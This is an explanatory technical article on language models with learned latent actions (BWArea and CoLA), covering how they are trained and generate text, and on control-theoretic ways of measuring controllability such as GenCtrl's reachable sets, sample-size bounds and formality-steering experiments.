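# Controllability of language models through learned latent actions: what it means and how to measure it

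## What is a latent action, and why give one to a language model?

A latent action is a code that a neural network learns from unlabelled data. A second network takes the code as an extra input, so changing the code can change the output. Researchers first used latent actions in robotics and video games, where recordings are plentiful but seldom include the commands behind the movement they show. Two papers from a group based mainly at Nanjing University applied the idea to text. In *BWArea Model*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from scratch with 64 codes. In *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) added codes to the existing eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and called the result CoLA. Both papers present the codes as a way to make language models more controllable.

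### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

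Training uses the same distribution. The model receives real text, and at each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the probability is high and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

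How low can the loss go? That depends on how uncertain the next token really is, and the standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. In 1948 Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it as

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

which is the average of −log p over all the possible outcomes. One of Shannon's examples has four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These are close to the textbook's figures and easier to work with, so let "all", "the", "your" and "that" have them, in that order. With logarithms to base 2, the four values of −log p are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the entropy is

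½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, the usual unit for prediction losses. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so 1.75 bits is about 1.21 nats. The entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four options, if all four tokens were equally likely, and zero if one of them were certain.

Now suppose that a code accompanies each token: code 1 if the token is "all", code 2 if it is any of the others. Half the time the code is 1 and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time it is 2, and the three remaining tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. On average, then, 0.75 bits of uncertainty remain once the code is known. The code has removed exactly 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. This reduction is the mutual information between token and code:

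I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A).

Mutual information measures association only. The figure is the same whether the code brought the token about or somebody wrote the code down afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning on text

A language model trained only to minimise prediction loss learns to imitate its training text. Developers who want something else, such as correct answers or responses that people prefer, usually use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, an agent in a given state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward.

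*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these terms usually apply to text. The state is the prompt plus everything generated so far. The action is the next token, and taking it appends that token to the text. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the model receives a single number, such as a mark for a correct answer or a score from a reward model (a network trained on human preferences). The policy is the language model.

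Maximising a learned reward alone tends to go wrong. The policy may come to exploit errors in the reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the model as it stood before RL. The training objective becomes the expected value of

reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π − log π_ref over what the policy in training generates. Suppose that RL makes the four-token model swap the probabilities of "all" and "that", so that "that" rises from 1/8 to 1/2 and "all" falls from 1/2 to 1/8. The divergence is then ½ × 2 − ⅛ × 2 = 0.75 bits, or 0.52 nats, and the change is worthwhile only if it earns more reward than β times that amount.

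Treating each token as an action is one option. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts it with treating the whole response as one action with one reward. It notes that even when each token is an action, the reward scores the entire response. The learning algorithm then has to determine which of perhaps several hundred tokens contributed to the reward.

The token-level version also has a very large action space. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the policy has that many actions at every step and more than 16 billion possible two-action sequences. With 64 actions, there would be 4,096 such sequences. In the CoLA paper, Jia and colleagues call the token-level action space excessively large and say it makes computation inefficient and training difficult.

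By itself, the argument from size is weaker than it seems. A trained language model gives nearly all of the 128,000 tokens a negligible probability in any given context. An entropy of 1.75 bits is equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens, however large the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues consider the full-vocabulary formulation a reasonable default that has worked in practice, and note that researchers have tried latent actions only on models of moderate size. CoLA also selects one code for every token, so a response of 500 tokens still takes 500 decisions, each with fewer options. The codes would help much only if they divided up the options more usefully than the vocabulary does. Both research teams expect this, and describe the codes as carrying meaning of their own.

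### Actions that nobody recorded

The method for finding such codes comes from research on imitation learning. The simplest way to train an agent to imitate an expert is to have it predict the expert's action from the state, which requires data that pairs states with actions. Internet video doesn't include the actions. For example, a gameplay video shows the game but not the button presses.

*Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2018) defines a latent action as the cause of the transition between two consecutive observations. The paper compares the problem to watching a friend play a video game before trying it yourself. You can learn the aim of the game and the kinds of moves it allows by watching, and you need the joystick only to find out which control does what. The paper's network predicts a separate next state for each latent action, and training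 corrects only the prediction closest to what happened. Correcting all of them would push every prediction towards the average. If a character steps left half the time and right half the time, that average is standing still, which the character never does. The network also learns how likely each latent action is in each state, which gives a policy over latent actions. Matching the latent actions to real ones then takes only a limited number of steps in the real environment.

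Edwards and colleagues described three problems with learning latent actions. A character that walks into a wall produces a transition that may look like a separate action. An action that the expert never takes does not appear in the data. The same code can also have different effects in different states. For example, if the agent is upside down, "move up" looks like "move down".

*Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) trains two networks. An inverse dynamics model receives the frames before and after a transition and infers a code. A forward dynamics model then reconstructs the later frame from the earlier frames and the code. With no limit on the code, the first network would probably copy the whole later frame into it, and the second would read it back out. Schmidt and Jiang therefore restricted how much information the code could carry, so that it had to summarise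 the change. In 16 video games, the codes often formed clusters that closely matched the real actions, although training had used no action labels. About 200 labelled transitions were enough to translate the codes into controls and outperform an agent trained for four million steps with ordinary RL.

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, trained a video model on 30,000 hours of platform-game footage and limited it to eight latent actions, few enough for a person to play with. During play, the network that infers codes is not used. Instead, the player supplies a starting image and a number from 0 to 7, and the model generates the next frame. Players can't tell in advance what each number will do, but Bruce and colleagues found that each kept its meaning across different starting images, and compared the experience to "learning the buttons on a new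 controller".

This line of work is still active, and its papers often use the word *controllable*. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), for example, describes the whole field as learning controllable representations from video without actions. The contents of the codes are less certain. According to *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), the aim is a minimal code that carries as much information as possible about each transition. In a clean simulation, the agent's own action is the most economical such code, but in ordinary footage a lot changes that the agent did not cause.

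Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, tested this with pairs of video clips in which different robots performed the same action. They inferred a code from the first clip's current frame and the second clip's next frame, then gave the forward model that code and the first clip's current frame. If the code had held only the action, the model would have produced the first robot's next frame, but the output looked like the second robot's. The code had carried the appearance of the future frame, either along with the action or instead of it. Lee and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear model, that when background changes vary enough, training for the best reconstruction always yields codes that contain some information about those changes.

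### Between one action and the whole vocabulary

In a language model, the next token replaces the next frame. An inverse dynamics model infers a code from the context and the token that followed, and a language world model predicts the token from the context and the code. The next token does not exist yet when the model is generating text, so a policy learns to choose codes from the context alone. In the CoLA paper, Jia and colleagues justify the transfer by comparing a text corpus to a recording without actions, because the corpus contains sequences of tokens but does not record the decisions behind them.

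The analogy between recorded games and text is imperfect. In the games, someone pressed buttons, and a researcher with a log of the presses can check the codes against it. Text has no such log, and the same paper acknowledges that there is no apparent suitable way to label true actions in language. In the token-level formulation, nothing is missing, because the action is the token itself. A latent action in text is therefore at best a useful invention. No hidden fact about the writer is available to show that the codes are right, so they can be judged only by what people can do with them.

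What latent actions can do depends partly on how many codes there are. The BWArea paper by Jia and colleagues describes two extremes. With only one action, the model predicts the next token from the context alone, as an ordinary language model does. With one action for every token, choosing an action is the same as choosing a token, so the policy must do the whole prediction task that the codes were supposed to simplify. In the four-token example, a single code leaves all 1.75 bits of uncertainty about the next token, and four codes leave none. Two codes can leave 0.75 bits, in which case the policy resolves 1 bit and the world model resolves the rest.

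BWArea has 64 codes for a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The codes can carry at most 6 bits per token, compared with about 15 for a free choice from that vocabulary. The hope is that with an intermediate number of codes, each will represent a useful decision, while the world model determines the wording. The number of codes doesn't guarantee this, because they might sort the possible next tokens by tone, by grammar, or by a statistical pattern that no person would recognise.

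Jia and their co-authors call the result controllable, but they use the word loosely. The BWArea paper connects it with lower uncertainty about the next token and with how easily the policy can be trained on a reward. As evidence, it reports that the model outperformed ordinary language models on nine of ten tasks drawn from text games and reasoning puzzles. The CoLA paper requires that the codes can shift the next-token distribution, and elsewhere counts higher scores in mathematics as better controllability. Bruce and colleagues used the word to mean how much the actions affect the video. Someone who wants a model to stay polite or avoid a certain subject would mean something more demanding, namely that they can pick codes and get the text they asked for from any starting prompt. A model might score higher in mathematics, or respond strongly to all 64 of its codes, and still not allow that.

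## How does a model learn an action space from text alone?

At the start of training, none of the 64 codes corresponds to any particular kind of text, so the language world model cannot use them and the inverse dynamics model has no basis for choosing among them. CoLA therefore trains the two networks together on real text. If an assignment of codes helps the world model predict the next token, it lowers the loss, so training reinforces it. CoLA trains the policy afterwards, once the codes have effects to choose between.

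BWArea, CoLA's predecessor, follows the same plan with smaller networks.

| Network | Input | Output | Parameters in CoLA | Parameters in BWArea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics model | context and next token | one of 64 codes | about 1 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Language world model | context and code | probabilities for the next token | about 8 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Policy | context | probabilities for the 64 codes | about 2 billion | 1.1 billion |

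### Adding codes to Llama

Llama 3.1 is a transformer, a stack of blocks. In each block, every position in the text collects information from earlier positions and then passes through a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The last block produces an embedding for each position, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the text up to that point. Ordinary Llama turns this embedding directly into next-token probabilities, while CoLA uses it as an input to all three of its networks.

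The inverse dynamics model runs the embeddings through four more transformer blocks, and the policy runs them through eight. Both end in a layer that scores each of the 64 codes.

The world model consists of Llama and two extra MLPs, which Jia and colleagues call the merge module. Each code is itself a list of 4,096 learned numbers. The first merge MLP joins the context embedding e and the code a end to end, written [e, a], and computes

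h = W₃(SiLU(W₁[e, a]) ⊙ W₂[e, a]).

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices, SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second merge MLP combines h with the same code in the same way, and an output layer turns the result into next-token probabilities.

In this formula, multiplying W₁ by the joined list is the same as multiplying e by one part of the matrix and a by the other, then adding the results. A given code is therefore limited to adding the same offset in every context. Its effect on the next token can still vary, because SiLU and the multiplication combine the offset with the context, so the architecture does not guarantee that a code such as 12 will do the same thing in a recipe as in a contract.

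The merge module also works on one position at a time, so a code chosen for one token affects later tokens only through the token it helped to produce.

### The two losses

Write x₁:ₜ for the tokens up to position t and aₜ for the code at that position. The first stage of training minimises L_predict + β L_reg, where

L_predict = −E[Σₜ log p_world(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ, aₜ)], with aₜ = f_inverse(x₁:ₜ₊₁).

This is the ordinary prediction loss with a code added to the context. The inverse dynamics model has no target of its own, so it learns from the gradient of this loss (the direction in which to adjust each weight), which passes back through the world model and the code. L_reg is a small term that helps keep all the codes in use, and β scales it.

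The paper's abstract describes this stage as fine-tuning the pre-trained language model, but the formula in its appendix freezes Llama's weights and updates only the merge module and the inverse dynamics model. Llama therefore encodes the context exactly as it did before, and the codes' effects come entirely from about 1.5 billion new parameters.

This loss is lowest when the code separates the likely continuations of the current context, so that the world model can predict with near certainty which one comes next. The loss does not require a code to mean the same thing in every context. Some consistency may emerge anyway, because the same few layers handle every context and reusing a distinction is easier than learning a new one each time.

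The second stage trains the policy by behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded choices. The inverse dynamics model, now frozen, goes through the text and labels each position with a hindsight action. The policy then learns to predict those labels without the next token, by minimising

L_policy = −E[Σₜ log π(aₜ | x₁:ₜ)].

The policy can't always be right, since the label depends on a token that it has not received. The lowest loss comes from giving each code the probability with which it follows that context. If the policy and the world model were both perfect, averaging over the codes would recover the ordinary next-token distribution:

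p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ) = Σᵢ π(cᵢ | x₁:ₜ) p_world(xₜ₊₁ | x₁:ₜ, cᵢ).

Jia and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.09 between this average and the original Llama's predictions, so the two match fairly well.

The training text came from four public collections covering general web text, code, mathematics and Chinese, which total 1.1 trillion tokens. Jia and colleagues trained the inverse dynamics and world models on 200 billion of these tokens, chosen at random, and the policy on 100 billion. Each of these two stages took two weeks on 32 A100 GPUs, for a total of about 21,500 GPU-hours.

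The model that the team released for download had much more training than the one in the paper. According to *Controlling large langauge model with Latent Action (Llama-3.1-CoLA)*, published by LAMDA-RL, the team's code account, the team trained the inverse dynamics and world models on all 1.1 trillion tokens and the policy on 640 billion. Anyone who tests the downloaded model is therefore testing different weights from those the paper describes, and the codes may well have different meanings.

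### Keeping all 64 codes in use

A list of 64 codes is useful only if the inverse dynamics model uses them. BWArea selects its codes with a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a standard method for learning discrete codes. Its inverse dynamics model reduces the text to a list e of 16 numbers, and the program replaces e with the nearest of the 64 codes, c. Two terms in the loss pull them together:

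‖e − sg(c)‖² + λ‖sg(e) − c‖².

Here sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as a constant. The first term moves e towards the code, and the second moves the code towards e.

Replacing e with its nearest code c is a discontinuous operation with no useful gradient. The usual solution is the straight-through trick, which passes e + sg(c − e) to the world model, where sg (stop-gradient) treats c − e as a constant when gradients are computed. The expression equals c, so the world model receives a proper code, and the gradient passes back to e unchanged.

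The method's weakness is that it updates a code only when that code is the nearest to one of the network's outputs. Unused codes stay where they are while the outputs cluster around the codes already in use. This problem is called codebook collapse. Jia and colleagues report it in the CoLA paper, where VQ-VAE left far fewer codes active than their own method in a direct comparison.

It is hard to tell whether BWArea itself suffered from collapse. LAMDA-RL's *Pre-trained Models of BWArea Model*, the instructions released with the model, includes an example that fixes the code and prints the most likely token after "I like eating". Codes 0 to 19 give 20 different tokens, including "raw", "out", "bread", "meat" and "the". In another example, the inverse dynamics model labels the same three words and assigns code 45 at all four positions it reports. That is odd if each code is supposed to stand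 for a distinct decision, but four positions are too few to establish anything.

CoLA does away with distances. Its inverse dynamics model scores all 64 codes directly, and a procedure called Gumbel-Softmax draws one of them. Suppose that there are three codes and that the scores correspond to probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The procedure adds random noise to each score and takes the highest. The noise comes from a distribution (the Gumbel) for which each code wins with exactly its own probability, so the third code wins one time in ten. The procedure also converts the noisy scores into a list of proportions g, for example (0.25, 0.60, 0.15). The winner, as a list of zeros and a single one, is o = (0, 1, 0). CoLA then applies its own version of the straight-through trick:

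ô = sg(o − g) + g.

The value of ô is (0, 1, 0), so the world model receives only the second code. The gradient is that of g, which depends on all three scores. Training can therefore raise or lower every code's score at every position. A low-scoring code is still selected occasionally, and training then updates its 4,096 numbers too. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026), a successor for agents that handle images and text, uses the same method of assigning codes.

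The extra term L_reg is the average over positions of Σₖ gₖ log gₖ, which is the negative of the entropy of g, so minimising it makes g more even. This is a slightly strange way to prevent collapse, because it rewards the model for being undecided about each token, whereas balanced use of the codebook only requires different tokens to get different codes. An undecided assignment also carries less information about the next token, so the term works against the prediction loss. In practice it can't do much harm. The entropy of 64 options is at most 4.16 nats and the weight β is 0.001, so the term changes the loss by at most about 0.004 nats per token.

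There is limited evidence that the remedy works. Jia and colleagues counted how many of the 64 codes the model used during training, and with direct assignment the number stayed high. The comparison covers about 600 training steps, which at the main run's batch size would be about 0.6 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the full 200 billion. A code also counted as active if the model used it even once. The paper reports no collapse in a shorter run on a second model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-Math. These results don't rule out the possibility that the model uses a few codes most of the time.

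### One code for each token

The CoLA design allows the inverse dynamics model to look any number of tokens ahead, but the experiments use only one. BWArea also uses one, and Jia and colleagues leave longer lookahead there to future research. A code can therefore record only what the next token reveals when added to the context. If a writer is building up to a refusal over the next three sentences, the code at the first word can reflect the refusal only as far as that word indicates it.

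CoLA's inverse dynamics model receives only the immediate next step of the future, which is in tension with one of the paper's reasons for using discrete codes. Jia and colleagues chose them because continuous codes are prone to "shortcuts", in which the latent action captures only the immediate next step and misses the broader context. Limiting the model to 64 codes prevents it from copying the token outright, but doesn't give it information about the rest of the sentence.

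The policy has to produce anything longer than a token through a series of separate choices. This made the paper's tree search, a method that tries many continuations and keeps the best, too slow to run code by code, so the basic version treats a run of 64 codes as a single move.

### Generating a token

CoLA generates each token in two steps. First, the policy samples a code based on the context. The world model then predicts the next token from the context and the code. CoLA always takes the most likely token, so only the choice of code is random.

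The paper is not entirely consistent about how the world model chooses tokens. Its main text and its account of RL both say that the choice is greedy, meaning that the model always takes the most likely token. But the pseudocode in Algorithm 3 has the line "Sample the next token", which would normally mean a random draw. The conference version by Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Action*, keeps that line. It is probably left over from BWArea, whose Algorithm 3 has identical wording and whose generation formula does draw the token at random. The code that LAMDA-RL published for CoLA samples the action and then takes the most likely token, so the released model does choose tokens greedily.

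A made-up example with three codes shows why this matters. Suppose the context is "The soup was too" and only four tokens have a real chance of coming next. The policy gives codes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first three columns of figures show the world model's probabilities under each code.

| Next token | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Average over codes | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
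| hot | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| salty | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| cold | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| thin | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Generation goes as follows:

1. Llama reads "The soup was too" and produces the embedding for the last position.
2. The policy turns the embeddings into the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a random draw picks code 2.
3. The merge module combines the embedding with code 2, which gives the second column of figures. "Salty" has the highest probability, so the program adds it to the text.
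4. The context is now "The soup was too salty", and the policy chooses again. The model keeps no record that the last code was 2.

To steer the model by hand, a person would replace the code the policy draws in step 2 with one they choose. Code 1 would produce "hot" and code 3 "cold", but no code would produce "thin", because it is not the most likely token under any of them. An ordinary language model with the probabilities averaged over codes would still write "thin" about one time in seven, since its average probability is 0.15.

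Likewise, the real CoLA model can continue any given context with at most 64 different tokens, and with fewer if two codes lead to the same one. In most contexts, that probably covers nearly everything a sensible writer would put next, but it may leave out a rare name or an unusual number. The average over codes matches the original Llama well, but this doesn't remove the limit, because greedy generation never draws from that average.

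### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The base Llama 3.1 model continues text but is not trained to follow instructions, and the codes do not change that. Jia and colleagues found that the base model limited what RL could achieve on harder tasks, so they added a stage called fine-tuning under action guidance (FTA), which fine-tunes the world model on instructions paired with good responses. The merge module is now frozen and Llama's own weights change, the reverse of the earlier arrangement. The loss is again the prediction loss with a code added, but now over the response only. The two variants of FTA differ in where the code comes from.

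In FTA-I, the world model trains on hindsight actions from the frozen inverse dynamics model, each of which already contains information about the token to be predicted. This training changes Llama's embeddings, so the policy then needs another round of behaviour cloning on the responses. Jia and colleagues recommend this variant for varied data. On a narrow dataset, such as mathematics problems, they found that the loss fell suspiciously low, which they interpreted as overfitting to actions that revealed too much about the answer. The actions are worse at generation time because the policy has to choose them without seeing the answer.

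FTA-P avoids the mismatch by taking the codes from the policy during fine-tuning as well. The world model trains on the same kind of code it will later receive, and the policy needs no further training. This variant scored much higher on the mathematics data.

FTA-P may make the model less controllable, however. The policy picks its code from the context alone, so once the context is known, the code carries no further information about the next token in the training text (their conditional mutual information is zero). The world model therefore predicts that token best by ignoring the code. For example, if the training text continues "The soup was too hot" and the policy draws code 2, FTA-P trains the world model to write "hot" under code 2, as it would under any other code. If this went far enough, all 64 codes would produce the same text. Freezing the merge module and training for only one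 pass through the data may prevent that.

The last stage is RL, which changes only the policy's weights. It uses the same methods as token-level RL. In the simplest, the program generates a response, obtains its reward, and raises or lowers the log-probability of each code in the sequence in proportion to that reward. The policy has about a quarter as many parameters as the baseline model, in which RL updates all of Llama.

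With the world model frozen, RL can only change how often the model takes each path that the codes already allow. If no sequence of codes leads to a certain sentence, rewarding that sentence won't make the model produce it. Freezing also prevents RL from damaging Llama's weights, although the policy can still choose a bad sequence of codes.

CoLA also changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the policy before RL. It computes the penalty on the probabilities of codes rather than tokens. Under greedy generation, the prompt and the sequence of codes determine the text, so the distribution of texts cannot diverge further than the distribution of code sequences, and the penalty limits both. It may also penalize changes that don't affect the text, such as a switch between two codes that lead to the same token.

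### How BWArea differs

Jia and colleagues trained all three of BWArea's networks from scratch on 30 billion tokens of web text and code, which took ten days on eight A800 processors. The design follows TinyLlama, a small open model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 transformer blocks. The first 11 blocks of the world model read the context alone. A linear layer then adds the code at each position, and the other 11 blocks process the two together. A code can therefore affect half of the network's computation, compared with two MLPs at the end in CoLA.

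Those upper blocks also collect information from earlier positions, so BWArea's world model predicts the next token from x₁:ₜ and all past and current codes, a₁:ₜ. A prompt comes without codes, so the inverse dynamics model has to supply them before generation. CoLA needs its inverse dynamics model only for training.

BWArea and CoLA also differ in fine-tuning. BWArea updates the world model and the inverse dynamics model together on the instruction data, with the same loss as in the first stage, and then retrains the policy on the responses. This can change what the codes mean, so a list of what each one did before fine-tuning might no longer apply. CoLA freezes its merge module and inverse dynamics model, which makes such a shift less likely, although the embeddings they read do change. In both systems, RL trains only the policy.

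BWArea's paper and code differ on how to choose the token, in the opposite way from CoLA's pseudocode and text. The paper's formula draws the token at random from the world model's distribution. The example code from LAMDA-RL turns sampling on but restricts it to the single most likely token, which makes the choice greedy.

The formula also means that a code chosen by hand may be replaced at the next step. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the inverse dynamics model infers all the earlier codes at each step from the text so far, including what the world model has just written. Suppose someone picks code 17 and the world model writes "meat". At the next step, the inverse dynamics model labels "meat" afresh, and if it assigns code 45, the world model receives 45 as the past action.

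## What should "controllable" mean?

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, defines controllability exactly. It describes a system by its state, which is everything about its present condition that affects what happens next. An input changes the state, and an instrument measures an output. In a room with a heater, the state is the temperature of the air and walls, the input is the heater's power, and the output is the thermometer reading.

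The reachable set contains the outputs that some choice of inputs can produce from a given starting state. If the room is at 20 °C on a warm day, the heater can bring it to 24 °C but not to 16 °C. A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any starting state to any target. The room is therefore not controllable between 16 and 24 °C with only a heater, however powerful, but it would be with an air conditioner as well.

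This definition covers only what is possible. Suppose the room's dial were mislabeled, so that setting it to 18 produced 23 °C. The room would still be controllable, because some other setting would produce 18 °C, but the person turning the dial would have to find that setting.

In a language model with latent actions, the state is the text so far and the input at each step is a code. The new state is the old text plus one token. This also holds for BWArea, since its inverse dynamics model recomputes the past codes from the text. The output can be the text itself or something measured from it, such as its length or politeness.

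### Reachable and controllable sets

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) adapts these definitions to generative models. It argues that people who design control methods usually assume that the model can produce the desired output at all (reachability), that it can do so from any starting prompt (controllability), and that the output matches the request (calibration). The paper tests these assumptions separately.

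Their setting is a dialogue. It begins with an initial prompt x₀. At each turn the user supplies an input u, the model φ generates a text x, and a readout function h turns that text into a measurement y:

xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀), yₜ = h(xₜ).

If U is the set of allowed inputs, the reachable set after t turns is

R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y}.

The controllable set contains the values that are in the reachable set of every initial prompt. One awkward prompt is enough to remove a value, so Cheng and colleagues also define an α-controllable set, which tolerates a share α of failures:

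C^α = {y : Pr[y ∈ R(x₀)] ≥ 1 − α}.

The probability is over initial prompts. The paper's example has four: an empty start, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". Each input is a request for a sentence of length 1 to 10. Suppose the model can produce each of lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from exactly three of the four prompts, not necessarily the same three each time. With α = 0.25, the α-controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}.

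Testing these definitions requires two adjustments. A continuous score, such as formality from 0 to 1, has infinitely many values, so the method divides it into bins and accepts anything within a tolerance γ, where γ = 0.1 gives ten bins. It is also impossible to try every input, so the method samples inputs at random and is meant to find only the bins that a random input reaches with probability at least p.

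Cheng and colleagues measure calibration by the correlation between the requested and obtained values and by the average gap between them. One of their image experiments shows why calibration needs its own measures. When they asked image generators for pictures with a given colour saturation, two of the models covered the entire range from every starting point tested, but the correlation between request and result was below 0.1. These models could produce a grey picture, but asking for one made almost no difference to the saturation of the result.

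A model can also be fairly accurate without being controllable. When asked for an even or an odd number, the small language model SmolLM3-3B was right most of the time across prompts. It was still not controllable on this task, because from some starting prompts it could not reliably produce both kinds, which an average over prompts would not show.

### How many samples a test needs

*GenCtrl* has two theorems about sample size. The first concerns a single starting context. If a random input hits a bin with probability at least p, then m independent samples all miss that bin with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be no more than δ_R gives

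m ≥ max(N, log(δ_R/N) / log(1 − p)).

The second theorem gives the number of contexts, k. The procedure estimates a reachable set for each context and keeps only the values common to all of them. A value that fewer than a share 1 − α of contexts can reach will survive k random contexts with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. To keep the error in the estimated set below ε, except with probability δ_C, the test needs

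k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α).

The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ, since every one of the k reachable sets also has to be right.

Take ten bins with p = 0.05, α = 0.1, ε = δ_C = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001. Then:

- m ≥ log(0.0001) / log(0.95) = 179.6, so 180 samples from each context;
- k ≥ log(0.0025) / log(0.9) = 56.9, so 57 contexts;
- 180 × 57 = 10,260 generations in total;
- overall confidence of at least 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷ ≈ 0.90.

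The published software chooses δ_C and δ_R to keep the total small. For 95% confidence with the other settings unchanged, it would need about 12,400 generations, which is feasible for a model of CoLA's size.

The bounds require no assumptions about the model's inner workings, and they somewhat overestimate the number of samples needed. In a check on Gemma3-4B, Cheng and colleagues used 10,000 responses to establish which formality bins were reachable from one prompt, then ran the first procedure 200 times. The theorem required 104 samples, but about 40 would have been enough.

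Unless α is zero, the second procedure can leave out values that belong in the α-controllable set, contrary to a footnote in the paper. When α = 0.1, for example, a value that the model can reach from 95% of contexts belongs in the set. The procedure keeps it only if the model reaches it from all 57 sampled contexts, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%. In the example with four greetings, a test that sampled all four would return an empty set, because each of the four lengths is unreachable from one greeting. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that a model is controllable, but a negative result may be due to a single failed context. Reporting the share of contexts from which the model reaches each value would avoid this problem.

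### Asking a model for a given formality

In the main language experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They had another model write conversation openings as starting states, then requested a story with a formality drawn at random between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored the story's formality. If the score was off, the model received an automatic reply with the requested and obtained values, whether the text was too formal or too informal, and a request to try again. This continued for up to five turns. The first request included no examples in the 0-shot version and five example texts at different formality levels in the 5-shot version.

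With no examples, the controllable set grew, but none of the three models could reach the full range within five turns, and all three tended to write too formally. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. One turn with examples achieved more than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen and Gemma, but less for SmolLM3.

Full coverage did not mean good calibration. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median gap of 0.09 between requested and obtained formality. The models also overshot when corrected, even though the feedback gave them the requested and obtained values. In one sample dialogue, Qwen was asked for 25.65% formality and wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. Its second attempt, "i'm really fed up with the rain today", scored 25.24%. The first attempt closely followed one of the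 five examples, "Wow I'm so tired", which the prompt labelled 25% formal.

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no examples in the prompt, coverage rose steadily with size. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The largest model's average gap from the requested formality was still about 0.25, not much better than the 0.33 that picking a formality at random would give. (The paper's text gives five turns for this test, but the caption to its results gives one.)

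Results on one task did not predict results on another. When asked for a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range and Qwen3-4B covered 7%. Qwen tended to write stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. But Qwen was perfect at producing even and odd numbers on request, and Gemma was not fully controllable on that task.

Cheng and colleagues say their guarantees apply only to the inputs, measurement and distribution of starting contexts in the test. A new formality scorer or a new set of prompts requires a new test. The method also treats the model as a black box, so it can't explain a failure. It needs many more samples when several properties matter at once. Ten levels of formality combined with ten levels of politeness make 100 bins, which cannot all have a probability of 5%. With p = 0.01, the example above would need 1,146 samples per context instead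 of 180.

### Searching for the right prompt

The earlier *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) also applied control theory to language models, but searched for good inputs instead of drawing them at random. It treated a short prompt as the input and the existing text as the state. An output is reachable from a given text if some prompt makes the model produce it. The model is controllable in the full sense if every possible sequence of tokens is reachable from every possible text. Nobody could check that, so the paper defined a practical version, in which a model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of texts and targets if the share of cases where no prompt of at most k tokens reaches the target is at most ε.

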